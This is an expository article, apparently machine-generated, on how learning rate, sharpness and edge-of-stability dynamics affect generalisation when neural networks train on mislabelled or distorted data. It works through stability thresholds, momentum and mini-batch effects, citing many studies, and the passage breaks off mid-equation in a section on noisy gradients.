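# How Learning Rate and Sharp or Flat Minima Affect Generalisation from Noisy or Distorted Training Data

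## Corrupted training data and the terms used to describe learning from it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the errors. The learning rate is a number that scales each adjustment. Training examples usually include some faulty ones, such as photographs that are mislabelled, blurred or noisy. A network with enough weights can fit these faults exactly and do worse on new data as a result.

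A common argument holds that a large learning rate keeps a model from fitting corrupted training data. The theorems and experiments below test each step of this argument, and several of the results contradict it. The argument claims that large steps cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum of the training error, so training ends in a flatter one. It then claims that a flat solution cannot fit the corruption, because bending the function around every bad example takes sharp curvature, and that the difference between training and test performance therefore stays small.

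Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, trace the idea that flat minima generalise better, or perform better on new data, to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved a version of the whole argument linking learning rate, flat minima and generalisation for networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input. But flatter is not always better. In some of the runs by Galli and colleagues, very large steps took the network to the flattest regions that exist early in training, where it stayed for many iterations without reducing the training loss.

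### Loss, steps and curvature

The training loss L(θ) is the average error of a network with weights θ over all its training examples. When the network predicts a number, the error on one example is usually half the squared difference between output and target. When it classifies images, the error is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the given label. The loss is computed the same way whether or not that label is correct, so training adjusts the weights to fit wrong labels as well as correct ones.

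With a single weight, the derivative of the loss gives the slope. With millions of weights there is one derivative for each, and the list of them is the gradient, ∇L(θ), which points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent moves the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. If the slope along some weight is 3 and η is 0.1, that weight drops by 0.3.

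Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every update takes a lot of computation. In practice, each update uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training examples, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) used a typical setup in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, training on 45,000 images in batches of 128 with η = 0.01. This gives 352 updates per epoch (one pass through the data) and about 35,000 over their 100 epochs. The gradient from 128 images is only an estimate of the full gradient. The error in that estimate is called mini-batch noise, and η scales it along with the rest of the gradient.

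The curvature of a function is given by its second derivatives. A function of many weights has one for every pair of weights, and the Hessian is the matrix of all of them. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and the largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. For example, the loss L = ½(100u² + v²) has a Hessian with 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its sharpness is 100. Starting from the minimum at u = v = 0, a shift of 0.1 in u raises the loss by 0.5, while the same shift in v raises it by 0.005. This minimum is sharp because the loss is steep in at least one direction. Around a flat minimum, the loss rises slowly in every direction. Other measures of sharpness exist, but the word on its own refers to the largest eigenvalue.

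On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent with learning rate η diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the stability threshold. Classical theory requires steps small enough to keep the sharpness below this threshold, but deep network training frequently violates this condition, as MacDonald and Vidal (2026) point out in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*.

### Wrong labels and distorted inputs

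Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as truck, cat and ship. Either the labels or the images can be corrupted. In label noise, the image is intact but its label is wrong, as when a clear photograph of a truck is labelled "automobile". In input distortion, the image is degraded, as when a photograph of a truck is covered in random speckle but still labelled "truck".

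Label noise is symmetric when every wrong class is equally likely. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) defines it with a noise rate r and K classes, where a label stays the same with probability 1 − r and changes to each of the other K − 1 classes with probability r/(K − 1). Label noise is asymmetric when the chance of a given mistake depends on the true class. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10, which *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) follows, imitates plausible mistakes by relabelling some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs, and dogs as cats. This affects only five of the ten classes, so flipping 40% of the labels in each of them makes 20% of all labels wrong. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) collects these probabilities in a transition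 matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a label of class i changes to class j.

Asymmetric label noise is harder to learn from than symmetric noise at the same rate. If 80% of labels are redrawn at random from all ten classes, pictures of cats are still labelled "cat" 28% of the time, against 8% for each other label. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will therefore be right. If all the errors in a class go to one other class, the correct label is no longer the most common once the error rate reaches 50%. For this reason, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, kept the rate of flips into a single class below 50%.

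The word "random" is also slightly ambiguous, in a way that changes results. *NLNL* (2019) distinguishes symmetric noise that redraws a label from all the classes, including the true one, from symmetric noise that redraws it only from the wrong ones. If every label in a ten-class dataset is redrawn, labels drawn from all the classes carry no information about the image, but labels drawn only from the wrong classes do, because an image never receives its true label. When Baygorrea and Gomes trained on handwritten digits with every label redrawn from the wrong classes, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

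Human labelling errors are less regular, since their likelihood also varies from one image to the next. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes a human relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which about 18% of the labels were wrong, and one of the hundred-class CIFAR-100 in which 40.20% were. In most experiments, whether the noise is synthetic or human, the wrong labels stay fixed throughout training, so the network trains on the same false label in every epoch and has many chances to fit it. Some theoretical work instead uses fresh label noise, which perturbs the labels anew at every step, so there are no fixed wrong labels to memorise.

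Input distortion ranges from mild changes to complete replacement of the image. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues added Gaussian noise, isolated black and white pixels, or blur to some of the CIFAR-10 training images. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel, with probability p, by a random shade of grey. At p = 0.8 a person can make out almost nothing, yet small networks trained on such images still classified about 70% or more of clean test images correctly on three datasets. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) replaced a fifth of the images in a set of handwritten digits with pure noise and, in a separate run, gave a fifth of them wrong labels. Only the wrong labels noticeably hurt performance on held-out data. They suggest that pure noise lies far from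 any real digit, so fitting it uses up capacity without disturbing the boundaries between real classes, whereas a mislabelled digit lies among correctly labelled ones.

### Generalisation gap, corruption penalty and fit difference

Three quantities describe how well a network has coped with corrupted data, and discussions often run them together.

The generalisation gap is accuracy on the training set, measured against the given labels, including the wrong ones, minus accuracy on a clean test set. The corruption penalty is clean test accuracy after training on clean data minus clean test accuracy after training on corrupted data. The fit difference is training accuracy on the correctly labelled examples minus training accuracy on the wrongly labelled ones, where a prediction on a wrongly labelled example counts as accurate if it matches the wrong label.

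If half the labels in a ten-class dataset are redrawn at random from all ten classes, 55% of the labels are still correct: the untouched half, plus the tenth of the redrawn half that lands on the right class by chance. (Baygorrea and Gomes's formula for the share of wrong labels, ρ(N − 1)/N, where ρ is the redrawn fraction and N the number of classes, gives the matching 45%.) A classifier that identifies the true class of every image therefore scores 55% in training and 100% on the clean test, so its generalisation gap is minus 45 points.

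Now take a network that memorises, fitting each wrong label individually with no benefit on new data. It scores 100% in training, so any mistake on the test makes its gap positive. How large the gap is depends on what the network does with unfamiliar images. Suppose it copies the label of the most similar training image, and suppose that image always shows the right kind of object. It will then be right 55% of the time. If the same network would have reached 100% on the test after training on clean labels, the figures are these:

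| | Perfect classifier | Memorising network that copies labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy, labels as given | 55% | 100% |
| Accuracy on a clean test set | 100% | 55% |
| Generalisation gap | −45 points | +45 points |
| Corruption penalty | 0 points | 45 points |
| Fit difference | 100 points | 0 points |

A large fit difference is desirable because it means the network has learned the good labels and not the bad ones. A large positive generalisation gap is usually undesirable, but a gap near zero, as expected from the common argument, does not show that the network has learned well here. If the network memorises half of the wrong labels and its test accuracy falls halfway from 100% to 55%, training and test accuracy are both 77.5%, so the gap is zero. A network that guesses at random also has a gap of zero.

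The negative gap arises because the training labels are noisy and the test labels are clean. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the textbook setting, in which training and test examples come from the same source and the gap is the absolute difference between the two error rates. If the test labels were equally noisy, the perfect classifier would score 55% accuracy on both sets and have no gap, while any network that fitted every training label would have a gap of at least 45 points.

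*RATT* (2021) gives theoretical support for preferring a large fit difference. It proves that if a model trained on a mixture of correctly and randomly labelled data ends up with low error on the correct part and high error on the random part, its error on new data must be low. An experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is consistent with this. It used a vision transformer, a type of image network, on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with 10% of the labels wrong. A penalty on memorisation lowered training accuracy on the mislabelled images and left it high on the rest. The generalisation gap shrank, and test accuracy peaked at a penalty strength where training accuracy differed clearly between the two groups.

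The memorisation gap, like the fit difference, subtracts one training accuracy from another, but a large memorisation gap is a bad sign, whereas a large fit difference is a good one. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, define the memorisation gap as training accuracy on all examples minus training accuracy on the mislabelled ones, both scored against the original, correct labels. The copying network in the table would have a memorisation gap of 55 points, and the perfect classifier would have a gap of zero.

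A small fit difference does not always come with a large corruption penalty. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on problems such as addition, some with false answers like 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and gave the correct sum even for the problems with false answers. Later they memorised the false answers. By the end they reproduced nearly all the training answers, true and false, and solved nearly all new problems correctly. The fit difference and generalisation gap were both close to zero, and the memorisation had done no visible harm.

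The fit difference has no meaning when only the inputs are distorted, because every label is correct. The corruption penalty still applies, but it doesn't measure improvements on distorted test images. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that distorting 10% of the training images barely changed results on clean test images and greatly improved them on distorted ones.

### Networks that fit random labels

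The example above assumed a memorising network. In 2016 it was still reasonable to doubt that ordinary networks would behave like that. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, usually cited by its 2017 publication date), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took standard image networks and replaced every training label with a random one, keeping everything else the same, including the learning-rate schedule.

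The networks still fitted the random labels. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level. The same network without regularisation (extra measures against overfitting) had reached 85.75% test accuracy after training on the true labels. Its generalisation gap on random labels was therefore about 90 points, its corruption penalty 76 points and its fit difference zero. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels was 95.20%. Fitting took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The outcome was the same when random pixels replaced the images. At every intermediate level of label noise, the network fitted the whole training set, while test error rose steadily towards chance as the noise increased. However, AlexNet, an older image network,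 failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Later experiments gave similar results. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) tested four ways of corrupting 40% of the CIFAR-10 training data. Ordinary training reached nearly perfect accuracy on the noisy set every time, but accuracy on clean data differed widely between the four. The runs in *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) show the same pattern, with heavier corruption slowing the early stages of training but not preventing an almost complete fit.

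Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. Some network with about 122,000 weights can therefore fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their correct labels and the 10,000 test images with false ones, if the images are cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, as in the experiment. That network would classify every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. Since good and terrible solutions can have the same training accuracy, something other than the fit must determine which one training reaches. The starting weights, the mini-batches and the learning rate are all candidates, and flatness is one proposed description of what the good solutions share.

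Flatness alone cannot explain generalisation. For a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss, is XᵀX/n, where X is the table of inputs. It doesn't depend on the weights or the labels, so a linear model that fits wrong labels sits in as flat a minimum as one that fits the right ones. Solutions can still differ in the size of their weights, and Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD started from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. But size was also a poor guide to performance. On handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the size of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that they know of no theorem linking a property of an individual solution, such as small weights, to good generalisation. Flatness is also a property of this kind, and the result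 of Qiao and colleagues provides such a theorem only for networks with a single input. In a neural network, unlike a linear model, the Hessian changes with the weights, so the same data can have both sharp and flat solutions, and the step size can affect which of them training reaches.

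## Why large steps make gradient descent oscillate

Gradient descent cannot come to rest in a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. A single weight θ with the loss L = λθ²/2 is enough to show why. The minimum lies at θ = 0, the curvature is λ everywhere, and the slope at θ is λθ, so one update gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηλθₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ

Every step multiplies the weight by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. With λ = 10 and a start at θ = 1, four learning rates behave as follows:

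| Learning rate η | Factor 1 − ηλ | First values of θ | Distance from the minimum after 10 steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.001 | smooth approach |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0.001 | damped oscillation |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 1, −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 | 0.35 | slow oscillation |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | 2.59 | divergence |

At η = 0.1 the factor is zero and the weight reaches the minimum in one step. Larger learning rates overshoot to the other side. Overshooting does no harm as long as the weight ends each step closer to the minimum than it started, which is why 0.15 does as well as 0.05. At 0.19 each step takes the weight across the minimum to nine tenths of its previous distance, and at 0.21 each step leaves it farther away. After 50 steps at 0.21 the weight is about 117 from the minimum, and the loss, which grows with the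 square of the distance, is nearly 14,000 times its starting value.

The weight converges only if ηλ is between 0 and 2. When ηλ = 2, each step multiplies the weight by −1, so it jumps between 1 and −1 forever. The learning rate must therefore be below 2/λ, which is 0.2 here, or equivalently the curvature must be below 2/η, the stability threshold. A run with η = 0.21 can settle only where the curvature is below about 9.5. The claim that large steps avoid sharp minima is based on this limit.

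### The sharpest direction sets the limit

With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into independent one-dimensional problems, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two directions whose curvatures are 20 and 1. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/20 = 0.1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the displacements from the minimum along the sharp and flat directions by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At η = 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. Progress along the flat direction is slightly faster, but twenty steps multiply the displacement along the sharp one by about 38, and the run diverges. One direction with curvature above 2/η is enough to cause this, even if millions of others are below it.

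Momentum moves the threshold. In Polyak's version, the optimiser keeps a velocity v, updates it to βv − η∇L(θ) and then adds it to the weights, where β is a number between 0 and 1. On the loss λθ²/2 this amounts to

θₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)θₜ − βθₜ₋₁

At the borderline, the weight flips sign at every step and keeps its size, so θₜ₊₁ and θₜ₋₁ both equal −θₜ. Substituting these into the Polyak momentum update gives −1 = 1 + 2β − ηλ, so the threshold is λ = (2 + 2β)/η. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where the velocity is about to carry the weights, and the same substitution gives a threshold of (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η). With η = 0.01 and the common choice β = 0.9, the threshold is 200 for plain gradient descent, 380 for Polyak momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum.

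Some optimisers use an average of past gradients as the velocity, multiplying each new gradient by 1 − β. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) gives a threshold of 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η) for these optimisers, or 38/η at β = 0.9. This is ten times Polyak's 3.8/η only because averaging makes every step ten times smaller. A learning rate of 0.01 is therefore not comparable between training recipes that define velocity differently.

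Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tested how much such differences matter by training small image networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, most of them forms of momentum, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. They multiplied each learning rate by the total weight the optimiser gives to a single gradient over time, which is 1/(1 − β) for Polyak momentum. On this scale, the curves of final loss and sharpness were almost the same across optimisers, up to the point where each optimiser reached its own threshold.

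### Sharpness rises until it reaches the threshold

Near any point, a quadratic with the same slope and curvature approximates a neural network's loss. If the sharpness at that point exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, gradient descent on the approximation diverges. Cohen and colleagues found that choosing a learning rate well below 2 divided by the initial sharpness does not keep a run stable for long, because the sharpness changes during training.

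Their experiments used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the whole training set and so has no mini-batch noise. In the basic experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, at a learning rate of 2/600. The sharpness dipped briefly, then rose until training accuracy reached 99%, but stayed below the threshold of 600. They called this rise progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG, a standard image network, on all of CIFAR-10 with a numerical method that approximates infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

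They next trained the small network at η = 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. When the sharpness reached 200, they paused, recorded the direction of greatest curvature, then resumed training and tracked the weights along that direction. The weights swung from side to side with growing amplitude, as they do on a quadratic whose sharpness is above the threshold. The swings were too small to affect the loss until around step 215, when it spiked. On a quadratic, training would have diverged. Here the loss came down again and kept falling over the following hundreds of steps, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold, a regime called the edge of stability.

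A further run showed that the learning rate holds the sharpness at this threshold. Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new threshold of 300. At the edge of stability, therefore, the downhill direction still leads towards sharper regions, but the steps are too large for the weights to follow it.

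The same pattern appeared in eleven small networks with two loss functions each, in a transformer trained on text, and in three standard image networks trained on the full CIFAR-10. To stay below the threshold throughout training, the VGG would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at η = 0.16. For networks like these, full-batch training at any practical learning rate reaches the threshold.

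Until training reaches the edge of stability, the learning rate often makes little difference to the path it follows. Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against the number of steps multiplied by η, so that 100 steps at 0.01 and 50 steps at 0.02 count as the same amount of training. For many networks, the curves for different learning rates coincided until each reached its own threshold. The runs all followed the path that infinitely small steps would take, and those with larger steps left it earlier. Along this path, the VGG's sharpness would rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so the network would leave it at any learning rate between about 0.0009 and 0.32. Their transformer and a deep linear network did not follow the shared path even at first.

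For this simple kind of training, the result makes precise the argument that large steps avoid sharp regions. Two learning rates that both stay below their thresholds lead to nearly the same solution. The solutions differ noticeably only when the larger learning rate reaches its threshold.

Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls near the end of training, because the curvature of that loss shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability assigned to the given label, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A low final sharpness can therefore come from confident predictions on the training set rather than from the learning rate.

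Lee and Lee also found that at very low learning rates, the final sharpness was below its initial value. However, each run lasted 200,000 steps, so at a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁷, steps times η reached only 0.02. The low-rate runs overlapped when compared by steps times η, and their loss had barely moved. They seem to have stopped in the early dip in sharpness that longer runs pass through before sharpening starts.

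### How the oscillation limits itself

Something in the loss of a real network must stop the swings from growing, and a quadratic approximation leaves it out. A toy valley shows what it is. Let x be the distance from the valley floor, z the position along the valley, and S(z) the steepness of the walls at that position, with the loss

L = ½ S(z) x²

The slope across the valley is S(z)x. It changes sign whenever the weights jump to the other wall, so its effects largely cancel over two steps. The slope along the valley is ½ S′(z) x², which has the same sign on both walls because x is squared. Each step therefore changes z by −½ η S′(z) x², which always moves the weights towards gentler walls. This movement is negligible while the swings are small, and it grows fourfold each time they double in size. It depends on S′(z), the rate at which the curvature changes along the valley, which is a third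 derivative of the loss.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this mechanism works in general. They follow two quantities. One is x, the displacement along the direction of greatest curvature, and the other is y, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Leaving out smaller terms, they obtain

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − γxₜ²/2)

The first equation is the rule from the quadratic example with the curvature set to 2/η + y. In the second, α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and γ is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. A cycle is easier to follow with made-up values, here η = 0.01, α = 100 and γ = 20,000, which give a threshold of 2/η = 200.

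1. While the swings are tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα = 1 per step and passes 200.
2. At a sharpness of 210, each step multiplies the swing by −1.1, so it grows exponentially.
3. When the swing passes √(2α/γ) = 0.1, the push towards gentler curvature outweighs progressive sharpening. At a swing of 0.2 the sharpness falls by 3 per step.
4. The sharpness drops below 200. At 190 each step multiplies the swing by −0.9, so it dies away, and once it is under 0.1 the sharpness starts to rise again.

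With a change of variables, these equations become a standard model of predator and prey populations, in which each quantity limits the other. If α and γ stay constant, the cycles continue forever. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles shrank after a few rounds, and the swings settled at a size of √(2α/γ), with the sharpness close to 2/η.

The weights meanwhile make progress in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues proved that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to the path of a procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The loss on that constrained path falls steadily. The observed loss lies above it by about x²/η, so it spikes when the swings are large and falls over longer periods. In experiments with a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a two-layer transformer, gradient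 descent stayed near the constrained path throughout training, whereas the path of infinitely small steps drifted steadily away from it.

Self-stabilisation takes time, so if the initial sharpness is far above 2/η, the oscillations can diverge before the curvature has come down. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is why warm-up (starting with a small learning rate and raising it gradually) allows training at higher rates. Each small increase leaves the sharpness only slightly above the new threshold, so self-stabilisation has little to correct.

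Damian and colleagues assume progressive sharpening and do not explain it. Their theory also allows only one direction to be unstable at a time. In practice the second, third and later eigenvalues also climb to 2/η, and they observed that the motion becomes much more chaotic when several have reached it. Some runs, especially with logistic loss, violated their assumption about fourth derivatives and needed a more general version of the equations.

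### Where the sharp direction comes from

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, connect the sharpest direction in weight space to particular training images. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded each image's loss. At each step, they examined the images whose loss had risen or fallen most.

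The images fell into recognisable pairs of groups. One pair was planes against a bright sky and other things against a bright sky. Another involved wheels and headlights, which appear on both cars and trucks. Whenever the loss on one group in a pair fell, the loss on the other rose sharply, and at the next step this reversed. Because these images are a small part of the data, the swings barely affected the overall loss until they grew large and made it spike.

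Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute the curvature to the size and usefulness of such features. Early in training, a network has no features fine enough to tell a bird from a plane, but it detects sky, and most images with a lot of sky show planes. Predicting "plane" from sky therefore lowers the loss quickly, so gradient descent strengthens the link. A small change in the weights that control the link then greatly changes the output on every sky image. The change helps the planes about as much as it harms the birds, which creates a narrow valley in the loss where the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. Further training amplifies the network's internal signals and narrows the valley. A feature unrelated to the labels would not have this effect, because the network would learn to ignore it.

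One of their tests used an artificial image, a plain block of sky colour. ResNet-18's predicted probabilities for this block settled during training, then began to swing between classes, as the explanation predicts. Similar pairs appeared in two other kinds of image network and in language models, where one pair was colons followed by "the" and colons followed by a new line. Such pairs also appeared when a small network fitted a smooth curve through evenly spaced points, none of which is an outlier in the usual sense.

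This evidence is suggestive, but part of it follows from the rule used to select the images. If the weights swing along one direction, the images with the largest changes in loss will be those most sensitive to that direction, and the loss will rise on some and fall on others. The finding that images in a group share a visible feature is more informative, because the rule does not guarantee it. However, the groups depend on visual judgement, and Rosenfeld and Risteski give no formal definition of a feature or an outlier. They conjecture that opposing signals cause the edge of stability.

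Wrong labels could plausibly add to the opposition, since two similar images with different labels also pull the same features in opposite directions. The CIFAR-10 runs used the ordinary labels, so they do not test this. Which examples a network learns faster at the edge is a separate question that matters for the memorisation of wrong labels.

### Models of the whole run

Self-stabilisation describes training only near the threshold and over a limited time. Researchers have since tried to predict an entire run, explain the spikes at the start of the edge of stability, and show why the sharpness moves toward 2/η.

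*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), by Cohen, Damian and three co-authors, models the average path of gradient descent rather than the individual swings. This path, the central flow, is a smooth curve that follows the downhill direction while the sharpness is below 2/η. At that threshold, it removes whatever part of the motion would raise the sharpness further. The model treats the swings as random movements and calculates the spread they need to keep the sharpness at the threshold. The spread can cover several directions at once, a case that the theory of Damian and colleagues leaves out. The model's predictions matched the long-term paths of real networks.

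Central flows take so much computation that they are limited to small networks and small datasets. They become less accurate as the learning rate grows, which is a problem because the steps matter most at high learning rates. They also work better with squared error than with cross-entropy, and may fail on networks with ReLU units, whose response has a sharp corner at zero.

A central flow also sets the size of the swings instantly, so it holds the sharpness exactly at the threshold. Real runs overshoot first. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, reproduces the overshoot with three linked equations, for the centre of the swings, their direction and their size x. The equation for the size is

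dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

where S is the sharpness at the centre. The swings grow while S is above the threshold and shrink while it is below. Growing takes time, so the sharpness climbs past 2/η before the swings are large enough to pull it back, and it then rings around the threshold with decreasing amplitude. Marion found the same overshoot and ringing in full-batch training of small networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Edge Flow is also cheap to simulate, at two gradients and one product of the Hessian with a vector for each step.

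Edge Flow also offers an explanation for the loss spike at the onset. When the swings suddenly become large, the path of the centre turns sharply, and a large step doesn't follow the turn closely. When Marion simulated the same equations with eight small steps in place of one large one, the spike disappeared and the sharpness still settled at the same threshold. Starting from larger swings also reduced the spike, because the correction began sooner. Marion infers that adding a little noise along the sharpest direction might steady large training runs, though the supporting experiment used a three-layer network and 400 images.

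Itin found a related delay in gradient descent with momentum. While the sharpness is below the threshold, each step shrinks any deviation from the minimum, and the deviation has to grow back before it is visible. With averaged momentum at β = 0.9, a run whose sharpness starts at half the threshold and rises slowly recovers its original deviation only when the sharpness is 8% above the threshold. A run that starts at a tenth of the threshold recovers it at about 12% above. Measurements in a network whose sharpness Itin raised at a controlled rate agreed with the theory without any fitted constants. Noise removes this dependence on the starting point.

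None of these models explains why the sharpness approaches 2/η from a distant starting point. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives the pull from an exact account of the loss. Let dₖ be the change in the weights at step k, and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along that change. Because dₖ = −η∇L, the change in loss over the step is

−‖dₖ‖²/η + ½ rₖ‖dₖ‖² = −½‖dₖ‖² (2/η − rₖ)

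The loss falls when the curvature along the step is below 2/η and rises when it is above. Adding up all the steps from the initial loss L₀ to the final loss gives

Σ ‖dₖ‖² (2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_final)

The loss has a lower limit, so the right-hand side cannot grow without bound. If the sum of the squared step lengths does grow without bound, the average curvature, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. Litman also shows that some point on each step has a sharpness of at least rₖ. The pull towards the threshold therefore applies to the sharpness itself, and it holds from any starting point.

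The one-weight example shows why the condition on the step lengths is essential. With λ = 10 and η = 0.05, the steps have lengths 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and their squares add up to only one third. The initial loss is 5, so Litman's lower bound on the largest curvature is 40 − 10/(1/3) = 10, which equals the curvature of the loss and is far below the threshold of 40. A run that settles smoothly is not pushed towards the edge. Litman's result shows that a run which keeps taking long steps must take them, on average, at a curvature of 2/η. It does not show that a network will keep taking long steps, or predict how long the run stays at the edge or how fast the loss falls there. The proof requires a smooth loss, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks.

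### Small batches settle below the threshold

All the runs above except Lee and Lee's were full-batch. Cohen and colleagues had already noted that under SGD the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value. Higher learning rates and smaller batches tend to lower it, but the learning rate alone does not predict its level.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (*SGD at the Edge of Stability*, 2026) measured the difference, which they call the stochastic sharpness gap. They trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness levelled off at about 208 with the full batch, 207 with batches of 1,000 and 191 with batches of 50, which is 8% lower than with the full batch. In a convolutional network, it was about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50, which is 35% lower.

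Their explanation adds mini-batch noise to the equations of self-stabilisation. To balance progressive sharpening, the average of x² has to equal 2α/γ. In full-batch training, only the instability above 2/η can build up swings of that size. With small batches, the random error in the gradient kicks the weights along the sharp direction at every step and supplies part of the swing itself. If the sharpness stayed at the threshold, the swings would become larger than the balance allows and would push it down. It settles where the shrinking of old swings exactly makes up for the new kicks:

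(2α/γ) [1 − (1 + ηy)²] = η²σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradient along the sharpest direction, and y is again the sharpness minus 2/η. For small ηy this gives

y = −ηγσ²/(4α)

The variance σ² is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so the gap should be too. Liao and colleagues found that the gap shrank somewhat faster, in inverse proportion to the batch size to the power 1.27. Because α is hard to measure accurately, they scaled the prediction to match the data at a batch size of 50 and compared it with the data at the other batch sizes. The agreement supports how the gap is predicted to change with batch size, but is only weak evidence for its absolute size. The derivation also assumes that α, γ and the sharp direction stay constant while the sharpness levels off, that only one direction is unstable, and that the noise is not too strong. Real runs with very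 small batches may violate all of these assumptions. Mini-batch noise also keeps the weights jittering around a minimum, which affects the final loss.

Batch sharpness does reach 2/η under SGD. It is the average curvature of the loss on a mini-batch, measured along the gradient of that mini-batch. Liao and colleagues credit Andreyev and Beneventano with identifying and naming it in 2025. Ordinary sharpness is computed from the loss on the whole training set, so it can stay well below 2/η even when batch sharpness has reached it. Lee and Lee's batches of 4,096 images were large enough for ordinary sharpness to follow each optimiser's threshold closely, but 2/η overstates how sharp the region around the weights is when batches contain 50 or 128 images.

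## Convergence speed against residual error at small and large learning rates

A learning rate far below the stability threshold avoids the oscillations but makes training slow. For the loss L = ½(10u² + 0.1v²) with exact gradients, the curvatures are 10 and 0.1. Stability in the sharp direction u requires η < 0.2. The flat direction v determines how long training takes, because each step multiplies v by only 1 − 0.1η. At η = 0.19 this factor is 0.981, and v needs ln(100)/(−ln 0.981), or about 240 steps, to shrink a hundredfold. At η = 0.019 the factor is 0.9981, and the same reduction takes about 2,420 steps. Even at the limit of 0.2, v would need 228 steps, because the curvatures differ by a factor of 100.

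### Noisy gradients leave a residual error

With exact gradients, both runs get as close to the minimum as anyone likes. With mini-batch gradients, neither does. Suppose the gradient along a direction of curvature λ carries a random error ξ, with mean zero and variance σ², drawn afresh at every step:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − ηξₜ

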